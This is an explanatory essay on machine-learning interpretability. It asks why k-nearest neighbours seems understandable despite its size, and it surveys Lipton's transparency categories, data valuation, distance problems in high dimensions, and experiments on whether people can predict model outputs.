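# Why a short description of an algorithm can make a huge model understandable

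## What does it mean to understand a model, and why is size not the whole answer?

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Machine learning means building a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. The resulting programs range from formulas with two numbers in them, which are easy to understand, to the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which are extremely hard to understand. Anthropic builds some of the best known of these networks, and its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the site where its interpretability researchers publish, opens with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

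Size doesn't seem to fully explain why some models are easier to understand than others, even though a person can hold two numbers in their head but not billions. K-nearest neighbours (KNN) stores all its training examples and answers a new input by a vote or average of the k stored examples closest to it. It may hold billions of data points, yet one sentence seems enough to convey what it does. Perhaps a short description could make a neural network understandable too.

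### How training produces a model

A model, as Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define it, is a fixed function that turns an input into a prediction with the help of some parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training sets. Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson from its introductory course, has an example with only two of them, a model that predicts a car's fuel economy from its weight:

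miles per gallon = 35.94 − 5.44 × (weight in thousands of pounds)

For a car of 3,000 pounds the formula gives 19.62 miles per gallon.

Training finds the two numbers by reducing the loss, a single measure of how far the model's predictions are from the true values in the training examples. The loss is often the average of the squared errors. Gradient descent reduces it by starting with parameters near zero, computing the loss, calculating which direction of change would lower it, moving each parameter slightly that way, and repeating.

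One step is easy to do by hand. An invented car weighs 3,000 pounds and travels 20 miles on a gallon. With both parameters at zero, the prediction is 0 and the squared error is 400. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes, is −120 for the slope and −40 for the constant, so raising either one reduces the loss. Raising each by a hundredth of the size of its gradient makes the slope 1.2 and the constant 0.4. The prediction is now 4 and the squared error is 256. The slope has moved away from its eventual value of −5.44 because a single car holds no information about how mileage varies with weight. Reaching that value takes many cars, both light and heavy.

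A neural network repeats the same kind of arithmetic many times. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing any negative total with zero. The outputs of one layer of units become the inputs of the next. Placing two such units between a car's weight and its predicted mileage turns the straight line into a line with up to two bends and raises the number of parameters from two to seven. A network that passes a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit through one layer of 100 units, and ends with a score for each of the ten digits, has 79,510 parameters. Commercial networks have billions, and Gambhir and colleagues give this as one reason people struggle to see which features a network extracts from its input and how it combines them.

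All of these examples involve two procedures. The learning rule turns training data into a model, and the prediction rule turns a new input into an output. In the car example, the learning rule is gradient descent and the prediction rule is the one-line formula. Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make the same distinction for lawyers, using hiring as their example. A "screener" predicts how a job applicant will perform from the applicant's characteristics. A "trainer" produces the screener, and it reflects human choices about which past employees to include, which outcome to predict and which facts about applicants to consider. If a police force chooses arrests as the outcome, its screener will favour people likely to make arrests. They argue that once these choices are made, the screener follows mechanically and cannot do "literally anything".

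That is a good reason for a court to examine the trainer, but a person could know every choice behind the trainer and still not know how the screener would rank a particular applicant. Gradient descent takes a few lines to describe, and the description is much the same whether it produces Google's two-number formula or a network with billions of parameters. A short learning rule therefore doesn't guarantee a prediction rule that anyone can follow.

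### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Researchers have often called a model interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton (2016) criticized this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and separated the ideas they had confused. He divided transparency, which means understanding how a model works, into simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The car formula is simulatable. Lipton noticed that the idea covers two separate demands, one on the size of the whole model and one on the amount of computation behind a single prediction. A decision tree, which sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches an answer, can meet the second demand without meeting the first. A balanced tree with a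 billion nodes is only about thirty levels deep, so a person could trace one prediction through it in a few minutes despite being unable to hold the whole tree in mind.

Lipton granted that what counts as a "reasonable" time is a matter of opinion, but human cognition is limited enough that people's answers can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Lipton concluded that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

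The philosopher Tim Räz reaches a similar view of trees by a different argument in *ML interpretability* (2024). He points out that a tree that grows without limit can fit any finite set of data perfectly, so it can imitate functions of any complexity. Its behaviour in one region of the inputs also implies nothing about its behaviour in another. In a linear model, a change has the same effect everywhere, so adding a thousand pounds to any car lowers its predicted fuel economy by 5.44 miles per gallon. This difference helps to explain why size makes a tree so much harder to understand. Each new branch is a separate fact to learn, and no general statement covers them all. Linear models also become harder to understand as the number of inputs grows, so Räz treats interpretability as a matter of degree.

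A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation, even if no one can grasp the model as a whole. For example, one node of a medical decision tree might represent all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warned against taking such explanations at face value. In a linear model of flu risk, the parameter for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

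Building a model from readable parts can also make it less accurate. In *Interpretability in ML*, a survey essay that follows Lipton's categories, Owen Shen (2020) demonstrated this on a small scale with images of handwritten digits. Shen trained a decision tree on five features that anybody can understand, including the width of the digit and the number of corners in its outline. The tree classified 33% of its training images correctly with three levels of questions and about 50% with ten. A tree that used raw pixel values reached 50% with only three levels, though Shen could not say why training had picked those pixels.

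Algorithmic transparency means knowing something for certain about how a learning rule's training will turn out. For linear models, the loss forms a bowl with a single lowest level, so when gradient descent settles, it has found the best available fit. In Google's lesson, for example, no other pair of numbers gives a lower loss on the car data. Shen's essay gives the example of the perceptron, an early method for separating two classes. If a straight boundary between the classes exists, training is certain to find one that makes no errors on the training data. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning had no such guarantees. Its training procedures worked, but nobody understood why or could promise in advance that they would work on a new problem. Lipton added that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

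### What Shen claimed about k-nearest neighbours

Shen accepted Lipton's point about size, giving the example of a tree with a billion nodes, but added that the number of parameters "is not the whole story". In KNN, the stored data serve as the parameters, so there may be billions of them. Shen still judged KNN interpretable because people can say cleanly what the algorithm does and can even see why it gave a particular answer.

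Later in the essay, Shen described KNN as an algorithm that "reports the labels of the points closest to the input", but could find no comparable description for neural networks. One candidate was that a model "finds parameters which satisfy certain constraints", which is of little use because it is true of most of machine learning. The other was that a network "learns a high-dimensional manifold that maps onto the input data". A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curved surface, here in a space with very many dimensions. This description doesn't help anyone predict what the network will output for a given photograph.

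None of Lipton's categories quite explains why KNN is so clear. It does badly on simulatability, because a person who worked out one distance per second would need more than thirty years to get a single answer from a billion points. It has algorithmic transparency almost automatically, because its learning rule is to store the data, which involves no search whose outcome could be doubted. Shen made the remark about KNN while discussing algorithmic transparency but presented it as "another level of understanding". That separation is right, because the remark describes what the model does to an input, which a guarantee that training finds the best parameters does not explain.

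Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, has a more precise term for this, "functional transparency", which means knowing the high-level rules by which a system transforms an input into an output. Creel notes in a footnote that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides learning and the one that results from it, and that Lipton's algorithmic transparency covers only the first. Functional transparency covers both. Shen's sentence about KNN gives functional transparency of the finished model, which is also the part Räz set out to study.

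Shen's comparison is a little unfair to neural networks, because it gives a prediction rule for KNN but only a learning rule for networks ("Finds parameters which satisfy certain constraints"). A network's prediction rule is also short: multiply by the parameters, add, replace negative totals with zero, and repeat for the next layer. For simple networks, this rule is complete and exact once you have the parameters, just as the sentence about KNN is complete once you have the data, k and a measure of distance. Yet the network's rule doesn't help anyone foresee an output, so brevity can't be what makes KNN easier to understand. Shen seems to have seen this, since the revised version of the essay, *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, in the online magazine The Gradient, adds that succinct summaries of models are easy to come by and that only some are "informative from a simulatable perspective".

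Gambhir and colleagues run into the same difficulty in their physicists' review. They liken interpretability to description length, the number of bits needed to specify an object in a fixed language. They argue that interpretability depends mainly on a model's form and very little on the values of its parameters. Newton's law of gravity, for example, is equally easy to understand whatever the strength of gravity. This supports Shen, because on this view a model could contain any quantity of stored numbers and remain clear as long as its form is simple. But they also rank deep networks as "barely interpretable" and compare them to pseudo-random number generators, programs whose output looks random although the code determines every digit. The code of such a generator can be very short, yet in practice nobody can predict its next output without running it.

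Shen's claim leaves two questions, and the more basic is what makes a description informative. One possible standard comes from philosophy of science. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Henk de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* counts a theory as intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Newton's law meets this standard because physicists can tell from its form alone that closed orbits are possible. Räz applies the criterion to machine learning and adds a second, the ability to work out how the output would change if the input were different. The sentence about KNN appears to do well on both, since we can tell from it that the answer will eventually switch if an input moves towards a cluster of stored points with another label.

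However, De Regt's standard depends on people and their skills, and the reviewer notes that it gives a sufficient condition for intelligibility without ruling out others. A reader of Shen's original post raised a related worry that if a good interpretation is a useful one, what counts as good will vary with the user and the task. Shen agreed in general, but thought AI safety work could focus on what is useful to the technical people who do it.

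It remains unclear whether a neural network can have an informative description at all, and the essay is weak evidence on this question. Shen wrote only that such a description "seems harder to find", and admitted to being less familiar with theoretical results about deep learning. Perhaps a good description exists and nobody had found it by 2020. Or perhaps what a trained network computes is more like the billion-node tree, an accumulation of separate facts that can't be summarized much more briefly. We can't tell which by counting parameters, since KNN can be enormous and still clear, and some very small networks have proved hard to understand.

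## Why is k-nearest neighbours understandable when it stores a billion points?

An answer from k-nearest neighbours depends only on the k stored points closest to the input. The other points are all farther away, so storing more of them doesn't make the answer harder to explain.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the idea behind k-nearest neighbours to the *Book of Optics*, in which the 11th-century scholar Alhazen used it to explain how people recognize objects. Mathematical study of the method began only in 1951. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved that, given enough data, it makes at most twice as many errors as the best possible classifier.

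### The algorithm and a worked example

Once the model has stored its examples and their labels, the prediction rule has four steps:

1. Measure the distance from the new input to every stored point.
2. Sort the stored points by distance.
3. Keep the k closest.
4. Report their most common label, or their average if the labels are numbers.

Suppose a model stores five points on a line, each with the label A or B, and the new input is 2.9.

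| Stored point | Label | Distance from 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0.9 |
| 4 | B | 1.1 |
| 1 | A | 1.9 |
| 5 | B | 2.1 |
| 9 | B | 6.1 |

With k = 1, the answer is A. With k = 3, it is A by two votes to one. With k = 5, every stored point votes and B wins by three to two. B would win for every input, so a model with k = 5 would be useless here.

Someone who knows the rule and the data can predict the output, explain what caused it, and work out how it would change if the data or the input changed. For k = 3, the points at 1 and 2 determined the answer by outvoting the point at 4. Removing the point at 1 would make the point at 5 the third-nearest and flip the answer to B, while removing the point at 9 would change nothing. Moving the input past 3 would also flip the answer, because the point at 5 would then be closer than the point at 1.

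The example also shows why a billion points need not make KNN hard to understand. The third neighbour is 1.9 away from the input, so only points between 1 and 4.8 can affect the answer. Adding a billion points outside that range, with any labels, would not change the answer from A. A person can leave the search to a computer without following it, because they know exactly what a correct result would be. Large systems often use faster searches that can miss a true neighbour. For those searches, the usual description of KNN is only approximately true.

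In *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024) describe a nearest-neighbour image classifier they built at Google DeepMind. Its error rate kept falling as its memory grew to the scale of a billion images. They contrast it with an ordinary neural network, where the most direct way to find out what a training image contributes is to leave it out and train again. Doing this for every image in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, would mean training 1.28 million networks.

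A person can also trace a single answer through a decision tree with a billion nodes. But training selects the question at each node, so removing one example might change a question near the top and everything below it. The effect of removing an example is easy to work out in KNN because it has no such questions.

### Putting a number on each point's contribution

Deleting points one at a time can be a misleading test of their importance. If a model with k = 1 stores two identical copies of the nearest point, deleting either copy changes nothing, although together they determine the answer. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared profit, avoids this problem. A point's Shapley value is the average amount it improves the model when points are added one by one, taken over every possible order.

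Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, wanted to use Shapley values to pay people for the data they contribute. For most models the exact calculation is hopeless, because it involves every possible subset of the data, and 300 points have more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. For KNN, they found a shortcut. They measured performance by the share of the k votes that go to the correct label. Number the points from the closest (1) to the farthest (N), and let c be 1 for a point with the correct label and 0 otherwise. The farthest point's value is c/N, and the others follow one at a time, working inwards:

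value of point i = value of point i+1 + (c of point i − c of point i+1)/k × min(k, i)/i

This works because two adjacent points in the ranking are interchangeable except for their labels. Swapping one for the other matters only when fewer than k closer points have already joined, and the last fraction accounts for how often that happens.

If the correct label in the worked example is A and k = 3, the points at 1 and 2 each get 1/3, and the points at 4, 5 and 9 get 0. The values add up to 2/3, the share of the vote that went to A. Sorting the points takes most of the computation, and Jia and colleagues tested their methods on up to 10 million points.

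This is good evidence that each point's contribution to a KNN model can be known in practice, but the numbers depend on the performance measure. The point at 4 votes for the wrong label but gets zero, because this measure treats a wrong vote the same as an empty place. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) proposes a different measure that takes no longer to compute and was better at finding mislabelled examples in most of the paper's datasets.

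A small change to the algorithm can also make the shortcut much slower. Giving closer neighbours more weight in the vote adds only a few words to the algorithm's description, but the exact method of Jia and colleagues then takes on the order of N^k steps. For a million points and k = 3, that is a billion billion steps, compared with about 20 million for the simple vote.

### When "closest" stops making sense

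All of this assumes that the distance is meaningful. A shop might use KNN with k = 1 to recommend jackets by height and weight. A new customer is 1.80 m tall and weighs 70 kg. One earlier customer, at 1.78 m and 73 kg, bought a long jacket, and another, at 1.60 m and 71 kg, bought a short one.

With height in metres, the distance to the first customer is √(0.02² + 3²), or about 3.0, and the distance to the second is √(0.2² + 1²), or about 1.0, so the model recommends a short jacket to somebody 1.80 m tall. Changing only the unit of height to centimetres makes the distances 3.6 and 20.0, and the model recommends a long jacket instead.

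The one-sentence description of KNN fits both models, so it can't be enough to understand either. A reader also needs to know which features the model uses and how it combines them into a distance. Hazard, Fusting and colleagues, who worked for a company that sells this kind of technology, list several such difficulties in *Natively Interpretable Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Irrelevant or noisy features can severely reduce accuracy. A small k makes the model sensitive to single bad examples, and a large k brings in points from other classes.

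Hazard and colleagues try to keep the choice of units from affecting which points are nearest by multiplying the feature differences together instead of adding their squares. In the jacket example, this makes the 1.78 m customer closer whatever the unit. But it puts a customer of 1.80 m and 120 kg at a distance of zero, because one of the differences is zero. They fix this by allowing for uncertainty in each measurement, which makes the distance harder to explain.

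A bad distance measure is at least easy to spot. Anyone who looked at the neighbours would see that the shop had matched a tall customer with a short one. Chen and Shah recommend inspecting neighbours to check the distance measure.

Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows, even if every feature is relevant and sensibly scaled. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999) proved in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* that, under broad conditions, the distances to the nearest and farthest points become almost the same. A squared distance adds one term per feature. When the features vary independently, large and small terms tend to balance out, much as the average of many dice rolls is nearly always close to 3.5.

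Their theorem applies to a fixed number of points, with each distance divided by the average distance. If the variance of these ratios shrinks to zero as features are added, then for any positive ε, however small, the farthest point is at most (1 + ε) times as far away as the nearest, with probability approaching 1. In their experiments, the effect could appear with as few as 10 to 15 features.

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points from a bell-shaped distribution. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances were around 25, and none were below 20. The average distance for such points rises from about 2.3 in three dimensions to about 24.5 in 300, while the standard deviation stays close to 1. The gap between near and far points therefore persists but becomes small compared with the distances.

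This harms explanations as well as accuracy. A little noise in the input can change which points are closest, so two nearly identical inputs may have different lists of causes. A few points, called hubs, can also become neighbours of many others without meaningfully resembling them. A hub that appears in the explanations of thousands of unrelated answers explains very little about any of them.

Real data often avoid the worst of this problem because they form clusters. Beyer and colleagues note that when an input falls inside a well-separated cluster, the points in that cluster really are closer than the rest. Ranking the points within the cluster by distance still means little, so they suggest returning the whole cluster instead of the single nearest point. A KNN model can therefore get the label right for a good reason, even though it chooses almost arbitrarily which examples to present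 as the causes.

### What a list of neighbours leaves out

A list of neighbours is also useless to someone who can't understand them. A doctor can compare three earlier patients with a new one if each record has five entries, but probably not if each has a thousand. A large k causes a similar problem, since few people would study 75 neighbours to understand one answer.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) calls the common view of KNN as "self-interpretable" overly simplistic for this reason. It adds that a list of neighbours doesn't show which features of the input mattered. One way to find out is to look for the smallest change to the input that would alter the answer. In the paper's example, a model with k = 1 correctly classifies an image of a handwritten 4, but changing 13 of the image's 784 pixels changes the answer to 9.

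Another way to explain an answer is to find a "sufficient reason", a set of features whose values guarantee the answer whatever the other features are. Suppose a model with k = 1 stores all eight strings of three binary digits, with only 011, 101 and 111 labelled "positive". The answer for 000 is "negative", and its third digit is a sufficient reason because every string that ends in 0 is negative.

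Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly in every case as the number of features grows. Their programs still found explanations in under two minutes for datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of points. But the proof shows a limit to how much the short description can help a reader. Anyone can see how far an input on a line must move to change the answer, but with hundreds of features, someone who knows the rule and has all the data may need specialized software to answer the same kind of question.

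Another objection is that KNN gives no overall summary of what it has learned. It has nothing like the single number for weight in the fuel-economy formula, and its neighbours explain only one answer at a time.

This is true, but the data can often supply the missing summary. The five-point model with k = 3 is equivalent to the rule "A below 3, B above 3" because the labels form two groups. If a million labels alternated at random along the line, no short summary could reproduce them, and any other model that fitted them all would be just as hard to summarise. Chen and Shah make a related point about accuracy: nearest neighbours work well when the data form separate clusters, and people can often identify and interpret those clusters.

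Shapley values can also help a little. Averaging them over many test inputs ranks the stored points by their general usefulness. The ranking describes the model as a whole, but with a billion points it is too long to be a good summary.

### When a neural network measures the distance

Photographs fail to meet several of these conditions. They have thousands of pixels, few of which mean anything alone, and shifting a picture slightly to one side can change nearly every pixel. The usual remedy is to pass each image through a trained neural network and measure distances between the network's internal representations.

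*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this at every layer of a network. For each new input, the method finds the 75 training examples with the closest representations at each layer and counts how many of their labels disagree with each possible answer. It then compares those counts with the counts for a separate set of labelled examples and chooses the answer with the least unusual amount of disagreement. The method was about as accurate as the network, with 99.1% against 99.2% on handwritten digits and 93.6% against 93.4% on traffic signs.

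Papernot and McDaniel also used neighbours to study a known mistake, in which an image classifier labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball". The ten closest training images with that label showed basketball players, seven black and three white, with a ball of similar colour in the air. These neighbours alone couldn't show which feature led to the mistake, because the players resembled Obama in skin colour, the ball and the position of their arms. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, the answer changed to "racket" and the neighbours became white tennis players against green backgrounds. They concluded from this change that the ball may have contributed to the mistake, alongside the skin colour that earlier researchers had blamed.

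In that case the neighbours helped to interpret an answer the network had already given. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (Ye, Leake and colleagues, 2025) presents NN-kNN, a model in which the stored examples produce the answer. A network extracts features from the input and from a sample of stored examples. For each example, the model adds up the weighted differences between its features and the input's. Each stored example has a radius, outside which it has almost no influence, and a weight that determines how strongly it votes for its class. Training can set the radii, the weights and the network together.

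They compared it with simpler methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and SVHN, a set of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| KNN on raw pixels | 33.9% | 46.9% |
| KNN on a trained network's features | 64.7% | 86.9% |
| NN-kNN, trained together with its network | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary network | 68.9% | 87.5% |

These figures may slightly overstate performance because Ye and colleagues used the test data to decide when to stop training, though they treated all the trained models alike. The networks were also small. Even so, NN-kNN lost very little accuracy by answering through examples.

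There is less evidence that the model is easier to understand, because Ye and colleagues gave examples and left a formal evaluation to future work. In one example, the film review "I loved looking at this movie" most strongly activated the stored review "I loved this film". This looks like a good explanation, but the model takes longer to describe than KNN, since a reader who wants to predict an answer must also know each stored example's radius and weight.

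The first two rows of the table matter more for Shen's claim. Shen's sentence describes both models equally well, but the second is nearly twice as accurate on CIFAR-10, only because it uses a different definition of "closest". The first model uses a sum of squared pixel differences, which fits on one line, while the second uses whatever the network has learned. The short description therefore leaves out most of what makes the second model good at its task.

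KNN is still partly understandable after this change. Once the network has produced its representations, anyone can list the neighbours, count their votes and work out what would happen if one of them were missing from the memory. But nobody can tell from the description alone which neighbours a new photograph will have; they have to run the network.

Deletion also becomes less straightforward. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, removing an image from the memory deletes it completely only if the network never trained on it. Otherwise, the image still affects the distances. Their system keeps the two parts separate, using a fixed network called DinoV2 to measure similarity and a memory that anyone can edit. They added 64 new classes of images to the memory without any training, and the system classified about 87% of the new images correctly while its accuracy on the original classes barely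 changed. On ImageNet, however, the neighbours' vote was right 83.5% of the time, compared with 86.3% for a linear classifier trained on the same features.

The network inside a system like this may be less of an obstacle to understanding than its size suggests. Geirhos and colleagues checked a random sample of their system's mistakes and found that the neighbours looked reasonable in every case, even where the official label did not. If the network's distances mostly match a person's sense of which pictures are alike, that person could often guess the neighbours without knowing any of the network's 300 million parameters. We would need experiments on people to find out how often they guess correctly.

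## Do people predict a model better when it is small, or when it shows similar cases?

Experiments give both ideas some support, but less than one might expect. People predict a model better when they can see a very short formula for it. Showing them similar cases helps in some tests, makes no difference in others, and sometimes makes their predictions worse.

The experiments also measure different things. In some, people predict a model's output, in others they judge whether the output is right, and in others they report whether they feel they understand the model. *Keeping Parts Honest*, a 2026 paper on explaining image classifiers, points out that someone can identify a bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model will misidentify it.

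### Two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. People given a model saw one that used either two of these facts or all eight, and they saw either its predictions alone or its full formula as well. Both models made the same predictions for nearly every apartment. The formula with two facts added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

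The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom had no model. The others saw ten practice apartments and then 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting the model. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst on average, even though they had all the numbers needed to calculate the answer exactly. The statistical test compared that group with the other three combined, including the one with the short formula, so it doesn't prove that the longer formula was worse than none. But the benefit of seeing a formula had disappeared by eight features, and a commercial neural network has billions of parameters.

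Being able to predict the model didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the short formula followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions. Both groups would have done better, on average, if they had copied their model's predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch the model's mistakes. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds the same amount for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are, so it priced this apartment far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

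A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The difference reappeared in the fourth, with 800 people, but not among those warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's details distracted people from the apartment itself. The effect of the warning fits that explanation, but they didn't measure attention directly.

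The visible formula did help the researchers, who designed the misleading apartments by noticing how much it added for a bathroom. A short formula may therefore help someone looking for a model's weaknesses even if it doesn't help someone pricing apartments.

### Following the steps and foreseeing a change

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues asked 1,000 people to work through models by hand. Each person tried a decision tree, a logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum into a yes or no) and a neural network with only three units in each hidden layer. The inputs were meaningless numbers, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

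Participants first calculated the model's answer for one input. They then had to say what it would answer if one of the numbers changed slightly. For the regression and the network, they could see their earlier calculations but had no spaces in which to redo them. Guessing would give 50% on either task. These are the results for the 930 people who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried their best:

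| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

The 54% is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This experiment supports the earlier point that a network's prediction rule can be complete and exact without helping anyone predict an output. People could follow the multiplications and additions somewhat better than chance, but doing so didn't help them predict what a small change would do.

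Size may be part of the reason. Slack and colleagues counted the operations each model needed and found that people took longer as the count rose, but their accuracy clearly fell only for trees. The networks needed more operations than the regressions in every case, so the study can't separate the effects of a network's size and its form.

### Predicting a model from similar cases

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports the most careful test of whether examples help people predict a model. One of the models it tested worked much like k-nearest neighbours (KNN) with k = 1. A neural network turned the input into a list of numbers, and the model gave the label of the closest "prototype", a typical example it had picked out in training. People therefore saw the prototype that determined the answer.

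The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted whether models would label film reviews positive or negative, and whether models would label people as earning more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal chose inputs on which the models were wrong half the time, so that knowing the true answer wouldn't help. Everyone made predictions before and after seeing explanations.

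In one test, people saw an input and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered version of the input. For example, the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" became "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". The model classified the original as positive, and the prototype closest to that review was another review with faint praise after a "but". The altered review still resembled that prototype, which correctly suggested that the answer would stay the same.

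Prototypes raised people's accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 percentage points, from an average of about 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 18 points. In the other test, people studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's answers to new inputs without looking back at the examples. Prototypes made no clear difference there (accuracy fell by 2.6 points, with an interval from −12 to 7).

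This pattern makes sense for a model that works like KNN, since a slightly altered input often keeps the same nearest neighbour, while an entirely new input usually has a different one. Memory may also have mattered, since some participants found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples.

In the same study, LIME, which fits a small linear formula to a model's behaviour around one input, raised people's accuracy on the income data by 11 points across the two tests, while prototypes raised it by less than 2. Neither method clearly helped with film reviews. All these results are tentative, because only two of the 20 comparisons in the main results were statistically significant, and about one would be expected by chance.

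In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested examples on a larger scale by asking 631 people to predict which of two labels a neural network had given a photograph. A photograph of a barn with a flagpole, for instance, might be labelled "barn" or "flagpole". Some people saw two training images from each category, some saw heatmaps of the parts of the photograph that most affected the network's label, some saw both, and some saw neither.

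Without explanations, people mostly assumed that the network would give the same answer they would. They predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its mistakes. Showing examples had no significant overall effect on either figure. Examples chosen to be helpful worked better than random ones when the network was right, but not when it was wrong. With both helpful examples and heatmaps, people predicted 44% of its mistakes. The heatmaps probably account for most of this improvement, since they improved the prediction of mistakes across the whole experiment.

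This result is relevant to the hope that people could guess a network's neighbours because its measure of similarity matches their own sense of which pictures are alike. People who rely on that sense will predict the network well as long as its outputs match their own judgments. To predict its mistakes, they need to know how its measure of similarity differs from theirs, and four example images rarely show that.

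*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more recent and more encouraging result. Two groups of 25 people tried to anticipate what an AI driver would do in a car-racing game. The group that saw typical situations from the game foresaw the driver's failures better than the group that got no explanation, but it was no more confident overall.

### Judging whether the model is right

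Studies of nearest neighbours have more often asked people to check a model's answers than to predict them. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a neural network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was correct. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training images with that label.

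On photographs of many kinds of things, people shown neighbours were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people shown no explanation and 72% to 74% for people shown heatmaps. On dog breeds, neighbours reduced accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%. The nearest images of the wrong breed often looked almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and most participants didn't know enough about dogs to tell them apart.

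These figures depend on the mix of images. The network had mislabelled two-thirds of the images, and the researchers had altered half of those to cause the error. When the researchers left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, neighbours gave the best results on dogs too.

The network in that study didn't use neighbours to choose its labels. Two of its authors later tested a classifier that did. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built a KNN model that compared images by a network's features and took a vote among the 20 closest. They also built versions that re-ranked the closest images by comparing small patches, and marked the five pairs of patches that mattered most. In all, 709 people judged the labels that these models and an ordinary network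 gave to birds or to everyday images. Half the labels were wrong. The results for birds were:

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Wrong labels rejected | Correct labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary network) | 41% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Neighbours (KNN) | 33% | 96% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matching patches marked (best version) | 53% | 86% | 69.7% |

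Seeing neighbours made people more willing to accept the label, whether or not it was right, while marking the patches made them more critical. When the researchers showed the same neighbours without the marks, overall accuracy fell from 69.7% to 65.7%, so the marks themselves seem to have helped. This fits the objection that a list of neighbours doesn't show which features of the input mattered.

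On everyday images, people shown KNN's neighbours did worse (75.8%) than people shown no explanation (81.6%), and marking the patches made no significant difference. But each group judged a different model's answers on different images, so differences between the images may explain some of the gaps between groups.

The display may also have put KNN at a disadvantage. It showed up to five neighbours, all of which had voted for the model's answer. People could see from the confidence score how many of the 20 neighbours had voted that way, but they never saw the ones that voted for a different answer, which would often have been the best evidence of a mistake.

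*EPIC* (2025), which explains image classifiers by showing typical parts of images, reports a similar weakness. Its explanations helped people work out which of two labels the model had chosen, but people still had trouble recognising when the model was wrong.

Doctors may gain more from examples. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, found that explanations through examples had the most consistently positive results, across 11 studies. In one, seeing similar past cases improved the accuracy of 16 clinicians, especially specialists. Some of the studies were very small, and the category includes artificial images and arguments for and against a diagnosis as well as similar cases.

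### Feeling that one understands

*EUCA* (2021) describes an experiment by Cai and colleagues in which 1,150 people drew pictures for an AI to identify. Those who saw similar drawings felt they understood the AI better and thought it was more capable.

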